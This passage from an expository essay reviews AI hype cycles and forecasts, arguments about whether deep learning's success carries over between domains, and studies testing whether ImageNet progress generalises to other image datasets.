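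Galanos objects that the word "winter" makes these episodes sound more complete and more regular than they were. AI is a collection of techniques, and many kept improving under other names. Statistical speech recognition was winning DARPA's contests just as expert systems were losing support. A language engineer who finished her master's degree in 2000 could choose what to call it, and she picked "informatics" because "artificial intelligence" sounded old-fashioned.

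A collapse like the earlier winters is now less likely, although the metaphor also suggests that another winter must come. Those winters happened when a few government agencies paid for most of the work, so one critical report could do great damage. Large technology companies now pay for much of it, and they have other income and can sell some of the results.

### Testing the hype cycle

The best-known theory of these ups and downs is the hype cycle, a curve from the technology research and advisory firm Gartner that plots expectations for a new technology over time. The curve starts with a trigger, climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations", and falls into a "trough of disillusionment". It then rises more gently to a plateau, where many people use the technology productively. Gartner places technologies on the curve using research, surveys, and conversations with suppliers and clients,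 and says that many take three to five years to complete it.

Gartner's analysts place every technology on the same curve, so the chart cannot show a technology that rises steadily without a fall. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, examined how Gartner treated 46 energy technologies between 2003 and 2009. They compared its placements of tidal power, solar panels and a type of coal plant with counts of news articles and online searches. Based on this comparison, they strongly criticised the method and suggested that Gartner base it on a mathematical model. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the pattern in Gartner's own databases and also found inconsistencies.

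The *Economist* article *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) estimates that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the whole hype cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. The estimates draw on many years of Gartner's placements and the magazine's own calculations. Railways and the internet fit the theory well, while cloud computing and solar power grew without a collapse. The magazine admits that data about moods are hard to test, but its estimates give little support to treating a slump as a sign of eventual success.

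Deep learning is a useful test because Gartner made a forecast about it with a specific timeframe. *How AI Fares in Gartner's Latest Hype Cycle* (Woodie, 2017) reports that deep learning first appeared on the curve in August 2017, already at the peak, and that Gartner expected it to reach the plateau in two to five years. One 2017 article was titled *Gartner Hype Cycle Suggests Another AI Winter Could Be Near*. Gartner (2017) was more confident, saying a month later that deep learning was "here to stay".

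The forecast was right that deep learning would last, and by 2022 the technique was in everyday use in translation and speech recognition. But the collapse that was supposed to come first is hard to find. Newspaper coverage of AI fell after 2019, and research interest was declining as late as 2020, according to the *Economist* article. But companies were still publishing more AI papers in 2019, and deep networks kept their lead in the fields they had taken over. Machine learning, the broader category, hardly seemed to move. Gartner placed it at the peak in 2016 and 2017, and in 2019 its analyst still described it as approaching the peak.

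Deep learning then reappeared on Gartner's curve in 2020 as generative AI, which consists largely of deep networks that produce text and images. BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024) reports that generative AI was past the peak by 2024. Deep learning was therefore either on the plateau or heading for the trough that year, depending on which label one follows.

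Other placements are just as awkward. According to THE Journal's *Cloud AI Slides to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024), cloud AI services moved backwards that year, from the slope to the trough. Gartner also removed "natural-language question answering" from its list in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. It judged generative AI to be past the peak in June 2024 but reported that investment in AI had reached a new high, according to 404 Media's *Generative AI Hype Cycle Is Hitting Trough of Disillusionment*. The curve uses a single line for enthusiasm and investment, even though the two can move in opposite directions. The driverless-car placements hold up better. Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2024* (2024) had moved the cars up to the slope, which their later growth supports.

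### How experts changed their forecasts

Experts also revise their forecasts after dramatic results, though not consistently. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in 2016, a few months after AlphaGo's victory in Seoul. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. A repeat survey in the summer of 2022 put the date at 2060, so six years of progress, including the first large language models, had hardly changed the forecast.

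The next survey took place in autumn 2023, after ChatGPT's release. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the forecast date had moved to 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. Forecasts for the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys moved by only about a year on average. ChatGPT seems to have changed researchers' general sense of the pace of AI much more than their expectations for particular tasks.

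The surveys can't prove that ChatGPT caused the change, since other systems also improved that year and the 2023 survey covered more conferences. The answers also depend heavily on the wording. When researchers were asked in 2023 when machines could fully automate every occupation, the combined answer was 2116, which is 69 years later than the answer to the question about tasks, even though the two questions describe rather similar achievements. Changes in these forecasts are better evidence of researchers' mood than of when such machines will arrive.

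### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

Share prices reflect investors' expectations every day, and investors lose money when those expectations are wrong. On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, an American index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported. The Nasdaq fell again on 4 December, to 24,187, according to Xinhua.

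This looks like the start of Gartner's trough, as did the summer of 2024. AI shares fell by about 10% then, and *Fortune* published Goldman's (2024) article *Generative AI is getting kicked off its pedestal*. The Nasdaq was at about 16,200 that August, and it was still nearly 50% above that level after the 2026 decline. Believers in the hype cycle could call the earlier decline a false alarm and the later one the real trough, but they couldn't have used the curve to tell the two apart in advance.

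Investors' worries in 2026 had little to do with the abilities of AI models. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) lists worries about financing, returns on spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. Gartner (2026) had reported on 1 October that companies' concerns about generative AI had shifted from what models could do to whether applications were reliable and worth the cost. Only 17% of organisations had deployed AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, while more than 60% expected to within two years. Gartner also expected organisations to cancel over 40% of such projects by the end of 2027.

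The fall doesn't yet amount to an AI winter. The chipmaker Nvidia reported on 17 November that its quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, according to Xinhua. So its customers were still buying, although they had probably placed many of the orders before the fall. Prices could also recover, as they did after 2024.

The sociology of expectations fits the episode best, because it explains how a fall in prices could do lasting damage. High share prices make it easier for companies to finance the data centres they need to build the systems investors are paying for in advance. If prices stay low, some companies will have to build less, and AI will improve more slowly than investors expected, which would seem to prove the doubters right. The theory doesn't specify how large a fall would be enough, and it doesn't cover midterm elections. A crash wouldn't necessarily waste everything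 already built. Britain kept the railways that ruined many of their first investors, and the fibre-optic cables of the 1990s now carry internet traffic, but AI chips go out of date within a few years.

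## Arguments for and against expecting success to carry over

People have made two kinds of argument against expecting deep learning to work on medical records because it worked on photographs. Theorists have questioned whether any learning method can be good in general. Critics of AI have based their arguments on deep learning's successes and failures, and some made predictions specific enough to check now.

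### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, seems to rule out inferring success in one domain from success in another. A learner here is any rule that takes in labelled examples and outputs labels for inputs it has not seen. The theorem states that all learners are equally accurate on unseen inputs when their accuracy is averaged over every possible way of labelling those inputs. With two labels, each learner is right half the time, the same as guessing at random.

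An example with three inputs shows why. Suppose A, B and C are each labelled 0 or 1, which allows eight labellings. A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to predict C's label. One learner copies B's label, and another predicts the opposite.

| A | B | C | Learner that copies B | Learner that reverses B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
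| 0 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |

Each is right in four of the eight rows, and no other rule would do better. Every pair of labels for A and B appears in two rows, once with C as 0 and once with C as 1, so any prediction of C from that pair is right in one row and wrong in the other.

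Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give a version in which someone predicts each morning, for three days, whether breakfast will be tasty. There are 128 rules for predicting from the days before. Each rule makes no mistakes in one of the eight possible histories, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. So the rules all have the same distribution of mistakes, as well as the same average.

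If all labellings were equally likely, ImageNet results would be no evidence about proteins, or even about next year's photographs, and nobody could learn anything from experience. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that even after a thousand years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one. The paper also shows that, under this assumption, the expected error rate with k possible labels is (k − 1)/k, which is 90% for ten digits. Programs do far better than that on MNIST, so handwritten digits are not a random draw from all possible labellings.

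Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that averaging evenly over all labellings amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. The narrower claim that no rule can learn from data alone still holds. A rule also needs an inductive bias, and a bias that suits one set of problems will be wrong for some other set.

Wolpert (2020) shows in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that a learner's performance depends on how well it suits the problems it actually meets, so the uneven spread of real problems does not by itself favor deep learning. His example is a scientist who tries several methods on held-out data and picks the worst. Over all possible problems, this scientist does as well as a colleague who picks the best. People would still prefer the colleague's approach, and Wolpert notes that contests with hidden test data rely on the same preference, which nobody has managed to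 state as a formal assumption about the world. Trusting a contest winner even within its own domain therefore requires assuming that the world is regular, and trusting it in another domain also requires assuming that the new problems suit neural networks.

### Do real problems suit neural networks?

In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) ask how networks of a practical size can do anything useful. With n yes-or-no inputs, there are 2^(2^n) possible rules for giving a yes-or-no answer, and describing a typical one takes at least 2^n bits. Once n passes 260, that is more bits than there are atoms in the universe. AlexNet took in far more than 260 numbers but had only 60 million weights, so the rule that sorts photographs into categories must be far from typical.

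One argument for expecting success to carry over comes from physics. Consider the pattern in 1,000 consecutive air pressure readings from a microphone. If it depends on nothing more complex than pairs of readings, describing it takes 501,501 numbers. If each reading directly affects only its neighbours, 2,000 numbers are enough. If the pattern is also the same at every moment, three are enough. Photographs have similar properties, and convolutional networks take advantage of both the direct effects being limited to neighbours and the pattern being the same throughout.

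They also have an explanation for why depth helps. A picture of a cat forms in stages that contribute the animal's shape and posture, the viewpoint and the background. A network with several layers can undo these stages one at a time.

This shows that a small network can represent the right rule, but not that training will find it. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) makes this objection and treats the search for the rule as the real puzzle. Some data also lacks the helpful structure. Cryptographers, for example, design their output to look random so that nobody can find a pattern. Lin and colleagues warn that even a simple process can produce very complicated data if some of its variables are missing, as they usually are in data about people. A bank's table of loan applicants leaves out most of what will decide who repays, such as next year's illnesses and divorces.

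In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue more broadly that neural networks are biased toward simple patterns. They measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Nearly all possible data are complex in this sense, since at most one string of bits in 512 can be compressed by ten bits or more. Real data are mostly simple, however, and even untrained language models with random weights tended to produce simple sequences.

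In their most striking experiment, they turned tables about subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks into pictures, with one pixel for each column. Neighbouring pixels in these pictures have no special connection, so the built-in assumptions of a convolutional network are wrong for them. A small convolutional network still performed well, but they judged it against a theoretical limit on its error, not against the methods that specialists use for tables. The experiment is good evidence that a network's bias is broad enough to learn something in a foreign domain, but it doesn't test whether the network would outperform those methods.

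### The case for general methods

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), AI researcher Rich Sutton argues from history. The essay, about two pages long, has become the standard statement of the case for generality. Sutton argues that computing keeps getting cheaper, but researchers plan each project as though the supply were fixed. Under that assumption, the quickest way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the task. This helps for a while, but progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge makes the program worse at using additional computing. Eventually, a simpler method that uses much more computation outperforms it.

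Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems that used knowledge of words and of the human vocal tract. Sutton dates this contest to the 1970s, but the wins in DARPA's test records are from 1987 and 1988. In vision, deep networks replaced hand-designed features such as SIFT. He concludes that researchers should build in only search and learning, the two methods that seem to improve without limit as computing power grows.

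Deep learning's first wins fit this argument well. In just over a year, deep networks beat established methods on telephone speech, photographs and drug molecules, which have little in common. George Dahl had worked on speech before he worked on Merck's molecules, and dropout helped with both molecules and photographs. If each domain needed its own kind of learning, a few people from one Toronto laboratory should not have been able to beat specialists in several of them.

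Some experimental evidence also supports Sutton's pattern. Goldblum and colleagues compared GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, with a vision transformer, which has fewer built-in assumptions about images. GoogLeNet did better on small datasets, while the transformer did better on the larger ImageNet. Built-in knowledge therefore seems to help when data are scarce and hurt when they are plentiful, though the test is imperfect because the two networks also differ in size. A combination of the two, with a mild preference for GoogLeNet, did well on both small and large datasets.

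The historical argument is weak because of its choice of cases. General methods won in all four of Sutton's fields, and nobody kept a list of the fields where people tried a neural network in 2012 and failed. Without that list, we can't tell whether three successes came from three attempts or from thirty, which would be much less impressive. The speech and Merck systems also kept parts that specialists had designed, so their wins were not purely wins for general methods.

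DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that scaling has kept succeeding and asks which problems this holds for. The answer must depend partly on the supply of data, since more computing is of limited use where data is scarce. A Go program can play itself millions of times, and the internet is full of photographs, but a hospital can't run a million clinical trials.

### The case against

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, responded to the excitement within days of Markoff's front-page story with a *New Yorker* article, *Is “Deep Learning” a Revolution in Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). He argued that deep learning was only part of what intelligent machines would need. He wrote that it had no obvious way to perform logical inferences and would probably handle causes and abstract ideas such as "sibling" poorly.

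In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) expanded this into ten concerns. Most amount to the claim that networks do well on cases close to their training data and badly on cases further away. He had tested this in 1997 with a very simple task, repeating a number. He trained small networks only on even numbers written in binary, then gave them odd ones, and a network given 15 might answer 14.

An even number in binary always ends in 0, so the output unit for the last digit never had to switch on during training. The weights leading from the last input unit never changed, because training adjusts such a weight in proportion to its input, which was always zero. So when given 1111, the network output 1110. A person sees at once that the rule is "repeat the number", but nothing in the training data favoured that rule over "repeat the number and end it with 0".

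Marcus found the same weakness in larger systems. A program that had mastered the video game Breakout failed when researchers moved the paddle to a different height. Sixteen networks that answered questions about short passages averaged 75% accuracy, but only 36% after researchers added a distracting sentence to each passage. If such small changes could make a system fail, there was little reason to expect its success to carry over to another field. He also thought contests gave a misleading picture because they supply every relevant fact, while no training set covers a problem like freeing a rope from the spokes of a bicycle.

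Another objection is that the early wins revealed more about the tasks than about the networks. People had known for decades that neural networks could represent almost any relation between inputs and outputs. The wins showed that recognising a dog or transcribing a sentence requires only a relation simple enough to fit from available data, without any explicit knowledge of dogs or grammar. On this view, each success shows that one more task is of this kind, but leaves open whether the next one is. Standards had also become more forgiving. Early translation programs were meant for intelligence work, where a mistake could cause a political crisis, but someone reading a foreign web page is happy with the gist.

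In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) draws on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to revisit what Bar-Hillel called the fallacy of the first step. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared the fallacy to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. Hubert Dreyfus thought the unexpected obstacle was always common sense, and Mitchell agrees.

She adds that people misjudge the distance between tasks. Recognising a face or crossing a crowded pavement feels easy only because evolution has equipped people so well for it, so they wrongly assume that a machine good at something hard, such as Go, must be close to mastering these tasks too. Benchmark names encourage the same mistake. A program that beats people on a "reading comprehension" dataset may have found statistical shortcuts in that dataset, and may be poor at reading anything else.

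Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *Datasets*, and Sayash Kapoor offer a more specific objection in *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, an essay from around 2022. They divide learning problems into perception, judgement and social prediction. Recognising an object is perception, and it has a clear right answer. Grading an essay is judgement, and reasonable people disagree about it. Predicting who will commit a crime or do well in a job is social prediction, and the outcome hasn't happened yet. They think success in perception is weak evidence of success in social prediction, where complicated methods have trouble beating simple regression.

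Narayanan and Kapoor accept that expert knowledge has sometimes helped AI less than people expected, but they think Sutton's argument fails outside well-defined tasks with clear answers. In a study of a car-financing business, the data scientists struggled even to decide what their program should predict, a problem that no amount of computing can solve. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the argument even for vision and language when the goal is real-world performance rather than high benchmark scores, because systems built without linguistic or cultural expertise spread the stereotypes in their training data.

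### Which sceptical predictions failed

Language models can now handle many of Marcus's examples of deep learning's limits. In 2018 he wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition. His example was an invented word, "schmister", meaning a sister over 10 and under 21, which a person can apply immediately. A chatbot given that definition and a list of relatives can now apply it correctly too. Language models can also answer two questions on which he thought deep learning had little to offer: whether one can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and whether a pin stuck into a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot or in the pin.

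His 2022 Nautilus article, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, became outdated even sooner. It reported that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, predicted that a person would die after drinking cranberry juice with a little grape juice in it. It also described deep learning as struggling with arithmetic. By 2026, language models were writing long mathematical proofs that passed computer checks. This also refutes the 2012 doubt about logical inference, at least as a claim about what such systems can do.

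The result of the experiment with even numbers still stands, since a small network trained in the same way would still turn 15 into 14. Developers got round the problem in these models by training them on so much text that few questions are far from everything in it. This worked far better than Marcus expected, but it makes his general claim hard to test, because hardly anyone can tell what lies outside the training data of a model trained on much of the internet.

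Mitchell made fewer forecasts, but she listed the description of GPT-3 as a "step toward general intelligence" among her examples of the first-step fallacy. GPT-3 did lead to far more general models in the same family. IBM had called Watson "a first step into cognitive systems", but its medical plans for Watson largely failed. Mitchell's warning is sound, since an early success doesn't prove that another will follow, but it can't be used to tell in advance which early successes will lead to more.

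Narayanan and Kapoor's reply to Sutton is also weaker than it was. They described his examples from language as narrow tasks with clear answers, but a reader objected that this isn't true of language as a whole. General models have since become useful for drafting, summarising and explaining, which have no single right answer.

### Which held, and which nobody can check

The claim about social prediction has held up better, perhaps because it rests on what is missing from the data rather than on a weakness of one kind of network. Language models can discuss a person's prospects fluently, but they have no record of events that haven't happened. Narayanan and Kapoor later corrected a passage in their essay implying that deep learning researchers believed the future was predictable. They now say only that researchers are surprised to learn how inaccurate such predictions are. The correction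 doesn't change their claim about the problems themselves.

Marcus was right about some contests too. In the 2021 NetHack Challenge, programs had to explore a dungeon that was different in every game, and a system of hand-written rules outscored the best deep learning entry by about three to one. His complaint that deep learning is unreliable has held up better than his complaints about what it can do, because models still sometimes get questions wrong that people find easy.

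In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* (March 2024), Marcus reviewed his earlier article and marked most of its claims "still true". He wanted only newer examples and a slightly softer title, to make clear that progress in some directions doesn't mean progress in all. He judged his article too generously on driverless cars, where he saw no commercial rollout, although Waymo had opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

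Several of the claims he marked as true are too vague to grade. There is no agreed test for whether a machine can "genuinely understand" language. In *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions in Artificial Intelligence?*, from the mid-2010s, he said that AI was nowhere near summarising an article in a way that people could trust. Programs now routinely summarise articles, but whether he was wrong depends on how much trust he meant.

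His forecast that deep learning would need help from symbols, the explicit rules and variables of older AI, is just as hard to test. He counts AlphaGo as a success for this hybrid approach because it combined neural networks with tree search, while Sutton counts Go as a success for general methods because search is one of the two he identifies. They agree on how the program worked, so its victory can't show which of them is right.

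### The optimists' record

Enthusiasts who put dates on their predictions did badly. Elon Musk promised in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million fully self-driving cars within a year, and Mitchell lists this among several failed forecasts for 2020. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. Marcus replied in 2022, and again in 2024, that deep learning had not replaced a single radiologist. Replacing radiologists is a somewhat different test from outperforming them, since a program could read scans better than a radiologist and still not do the rest of the job. But Hinton had drawn the conclusion about jobs himself, and it was bad advice for medical students. He had reasoned from deep learning's success with ordinary photographs that it would succeed with scans, and then that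 radiologists would no longer be needed.

Sutton's essay gives no dates, so it avoids this kind of failure but is less useful to anyone planning a budget. One general design now handles tasks such as translation and question answering, which once had separate designs, and this supports his argument. Goldblum and colleagues think it supports their own view too, though they note that transformers do a limited amount of computation on each input and so cannot run many simple procedures.

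Yet language models only partly fit the bitter lesson. They depend on enormous computation, as Sutton recommended, but they get much of their knowledge from text that people wrote. He wanted machines that discover things as people do, "not which contain what we have discovered". If the models owe their breadth to that text, their success is weaker evidence of what to expect in fields where people have written down little of what they know.

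## Tests of whether progress on ImageNet carries over to other images

Two years after AlexNet's win, the machine learning researcher Roger Grosse tried to predict which lessons from such contests would last. In *Which research results will generalize?*, Grosse (2014) argued that results like "algorithm A works better than algorithm B" probably won't hold in new situations, because datasets differ in size, complexity and the number of wrong labels, and any of these can change which method works best. He expected knowledge of the trade-offs between methods to hold up much better. For instance, dropout reduces overfitting but makes training noisier, and a developer can use that fact with almost any dataset.

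Grosse and a colleague once swapped one component of an object-detection program for another that solved the same mathematical problem, and performance collapsed. It took his colleague a week to discover that the two components stopped calculating at slightly different points. If such a small detail matters so much, comparing complete systems built by different teams may reveal little about their main ideas. Grosse allowed a few exceptions, such as random forests, which had done well across many benchmarks.

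Other researchers have since tested his claim, mostly with ImageNet, because so many network designs had already competed on it.

### New photographs in the same categories

The mildest test changes only the photographs and keeps the same trained networks and categories. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the process used to create ImageNet's test set. They collected pictures from the same website, Flickr, from about the same years, and paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to pick out the ones that matched each category. The new set had 10,000 photographs, ten per category.

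Top-1 accuracy on the new photographs was 11 to 14 percentage points lower for most networks. AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best network from 82.9% to 72.2%. In top-5 accuracy, the best network lost about as much as the field had gained in five years. But the order of the networks hardly changed, and a straight line described the relationship well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

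Along this line, each point of accuracy gained on the old photographs came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ones. This is evidence against a common worry that later networks might have become good only at the old photographs, because researchers had been tuning networks against them for years. If that had happened, the later networks should have lost the most accuracy when moved from the old photographs to the new ones.

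AlexNet also kept its lead over older methods on the new photographs. Recht and colleagues wrote their own version of Fisher vectors, the approach AlexNet's main rivals used in 2012, and AlexNet beat it by 21 points on the original test photographs and 20 on the new ones. Their version was much weaker than the 2012 entries, so the size of the lead means little, but the lead did not depend on the original photographs.

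The drop in accuracy is harder to interpret, because it depended heavily on how Recht and colleagues chose among correctly labelled pictures. At least ten workers judged each photograph, and its selection frequency is the share who picked it. For the main test, Recht and colleagues matched the selection frequencies of the original photographs. When they took the ten most frequently selected pictures in each category, the networks scored 2 points higher than on the original set. Accuracy on the two new sets differed by 14 points on average, about the same as the gap in accuracy between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks built since AlexNet.

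Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the matching had let some unclear photographs into the new test set because they got high selection frequencies by luck. They compare this to looking for fair coins that match trick coins, which always land heads, by flipping each coin ten times. About one fair coin in a thousand will land heads every time and pass as a match. Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture to 40 workers and got average selection frequencies of 85.2% for the original photographs and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for this difference, only about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained, so most of the drop came from harder pictures.

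In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2025) examined how the original selection of images had affected ImageNet. They rebuilt the dataset from LAION, a collection of 400 million captioned web images, by choosing images from their captions alone. The new version had 822,000 images in 915 of the 1,000 categories. Networks trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on these images than on the original ones. Accuracy fell by another 5 to 10 points when common categories counted for more, as they would in ordinary use.

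Pictures within a category look more alike in ImageNet than in the caption-based version. Shirali and Hardt attribute this to the workers, who could see each picture and reject an unusual view of the right object. A program that reads only a caption has much less scope to favour typical views. To support this explanation, they show that pictures in the rebuilt test set look more like the caption-based ones when their selection frequency is lower. They also searched LAION for captions close to the original captions of ImageNet's photographs, and the pictures they found were still more varied than ImageNet's. ImageNet's pictures are thus unusually typical, and networks' scores on them overstate how well the networks recognise objects in more varied pictures.

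### A dataset built to be unlike ImageNet

All these tests used networks trained on ImageNet, so they could not show whether the designs themselves were suited to anything else. Salaudeen and Hardt (*ImageNot*, 2024) trained the designs again from random weights, on a dataset about the same size as ImageNet but as different from it as they could make it.

Researchers built ImageNot from a LAION collection of more than five billion captioned images. They listed the nouns in the captions, then removed those that belonged to an ImageNet category or had too few pictures. A language model compared each caption with the noun's dictionary definition to check that the word was used in the right sense. The model had not been trained on ImageNet, so it could not bias the selection towards similar pictures. ImageNot has 1,000 categories with 1,000 training pictures each. Many of ImageNet's categories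 are closely related, such as its dog breeds, while ImageNot's are deliberately arbitrary. Nobody checked ImageNot's labels by hand, so far more of them are wrong than in ImageNet. A network trained to tell which of the two datasets a picture came from was right 97% of the time.

Salaudeen and Hardt chose nine well-known designs, ranging from AlexNet to recent networks such as a vision transformer. Because they knew how the designs ranked on ImageNet, they could have kept adjusting a network until its rank matched. To prevent this, they set the same tuning budget for every design in advance and widened the range of settings only if a network failed to train at all.

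The nine designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy ranged from about 40% for AlexNet to 60% for the best network, compared with 57% and 85% on ImageNet, so the best network was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both. Across all nine, the improvements over AlexNet on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.99 and fell along a line with a slope of 1.01. Nine designs can be ranked in 362,880 different orders, so the match is very unlikely to be chance, although a few designs score so closely that another run might swap them.

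This is good evidence that ImageNet's peculiarities did not mislead the field. If researchers had spent the 2010s competing on ImageNot, they would probably have recognised the same designs as advances, despite its wrong labels and lack of dog breeds. Salaudeen and Hardt conclude that, apart from its size and diversity, ImageNet may not be special as a benchmark.

The experiment is weaker evidence about what researchers might have missed, because all nine designs became popular after doing well on ImageNet. A design that researchers abandoned in 2015 because of a poor ImageNet score could have done well on ImageNot, but this comparison would not include it. The comparison also includes no method from before AlexNet, so it can't show that deep learning would have won on ImageNot in 2012. The later networks also used newer training techniques, such as blending pairs of training pictures, so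 the ranking reflects both design and training.

ImageNot also has the same number of categories as ImageNet, which may matter. In *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021) randomly generated 500 convolutional network designs that needed about the same amount of computing. They trained each from scratch on ImageNet and on eight other sets of images. Designs that did well on ImageNet also tended to do well at identifying 291 species of insect and, less reliably, at classifying coral and skin lesions. ImageNet performance was unrelated to performance at detecting cracks in concrete, because nearly every design did that almost perfectly. The relationship was strongly negative for finding power lines and for sorting landscapes into six types, so the best designs on ImageNet were often among the worst at these tasks.

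To find out why, Tuggener and colleagues cut ImageNet down to 100, 10, 5 and 2 randomly chosen categories. With 100 categories, the designs ranked almost as they did on the full set. With two, the ranking was almost uncorrelated with the original, even though the photographs came from the same collection. When the researchers compared each of the other datasets with the version of ImageNet closest to it in number of categories, the average correlation was 2.5 times as high as with the full set.

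These results conflict with ImageNot's on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten categories. Salaudeen and Hardt found that their nine designs roughly kept their order on it, while Tuggener and colleagues found a slightly negative relationship. Tuggener and colleagues used a very basic training method, with only ten passes through the ImageNet pictures and no separate tuning for each design, which adds noise to the rankings. Their designs also needed similar amounts of computation, while Salaudeen and Hardt's nine span a decade of improvements in size and training. ImageNet seems to predict large differences between designs well but small differences poorly.

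### Starting from a trained network

In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) tested whether pretrained networks that do better on ImageNet are also better starting points for adapting to other images. They tested 16 networks on 12 other sets of images, including food, flowers, pets, cars and aircraft. They used each network in three ways: freezing its weights and training only a simple classifier on its outputs, continuing to train all the weights on the new images (fine-tuning), and discarding the weights and training the same design from scratch.

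To average over easy and hard datasets, they converted each accuracy p into log odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Going from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer, from 49:1 to 99:1, while going from 50% to 51% hardly changes them. On this scale, the correlation between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the other datasets was 0.99 with frozen weights and 0.96 with fine-tuning. When the networks were trained from scratch, it was 0.55. The seven smallest datasets accounted for much of the drop, with a correlation of 0.29, compared with 0.86 for the larger ones.

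The near-perfect correlation for frozen weights held only when Kornblith and colleagues trained all the networks on ImageNet with the same settings. With the versions available for download, the correlation was low and not statistically significant. Some developers had used settings that changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a point but made the frozen network much less useful for other images. The harm was about as large as the difference between the worst and best of the 16 designs. This is close to what Grosse had feared, since a minor choice that helped on the benchmark could reverse the networks' ranking on other images.

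Fine-tuning an ImageNet network beat training from scratch in 189 of 192 comparisons, but sometimes by very little. The best network identified car models with 93.3% accuracy when it started from ImageNet weights and 92.7% when it was trained from scratch. For aircraft, the figures were 89.0% and 88.8%. ImageNet contains more pictures of cars than the car dataset does, but it sorts them into 10 broad types instead of 196 models. Fine-tuned networks still approached their best accuracy about 17 times faster than networks trained from scratch. Fine-tuning also helped when labelled pictures were scarce, although for aircraft this advantage had disappeared by 1,600 training pictures.

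### Eyes, leaves and satellites

Medical images are a harder test, because a doctor looks for small local signs such as red dots on a retina, while a web photograph usually has one obvious subject. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) trained networks on about 200,000 retinal photographs to detect diabetic eye disease serious enough to need a specialist. They measured the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen eye that needs a specialist a higher score than a randomly chosen eye that doesn't. ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet design, reached 96.4% when training started from random weights and 96.7% when it started from weights learned on ImageNet.

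The network's design also mattered little. Raghu and colleagues built a very simple network with about a twentieth as many weights as ResNet-50. Its top-5 accuracy on ImageNet was 73.5%, far below ResNet-50's 92%, yet it scored 95.8% on the eye images. They call such results comparable, which is slightly generous, since ResNet-50's shortfall from a perfect score was about a fifth smaller. On chest X-rays, ImageNet's weights helped for some conditions and hurt for others.

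When Raghu and colleagues cut the eye photographs to 5,000, starting from ImageNet's weights raised ResNet-50's score from 92.2% to 94.6%. A smaller network scored 93.6% without those weights and 93.9% with them, so much of the benefit of pretraining came from compensating for a network that was too large for the data. The researchers found meaningful reuse of ImageNet's visual patterns only in the lowest layers. Copying just the typical size of the pretrained weights, without the patterns, was enough to make training much faster.

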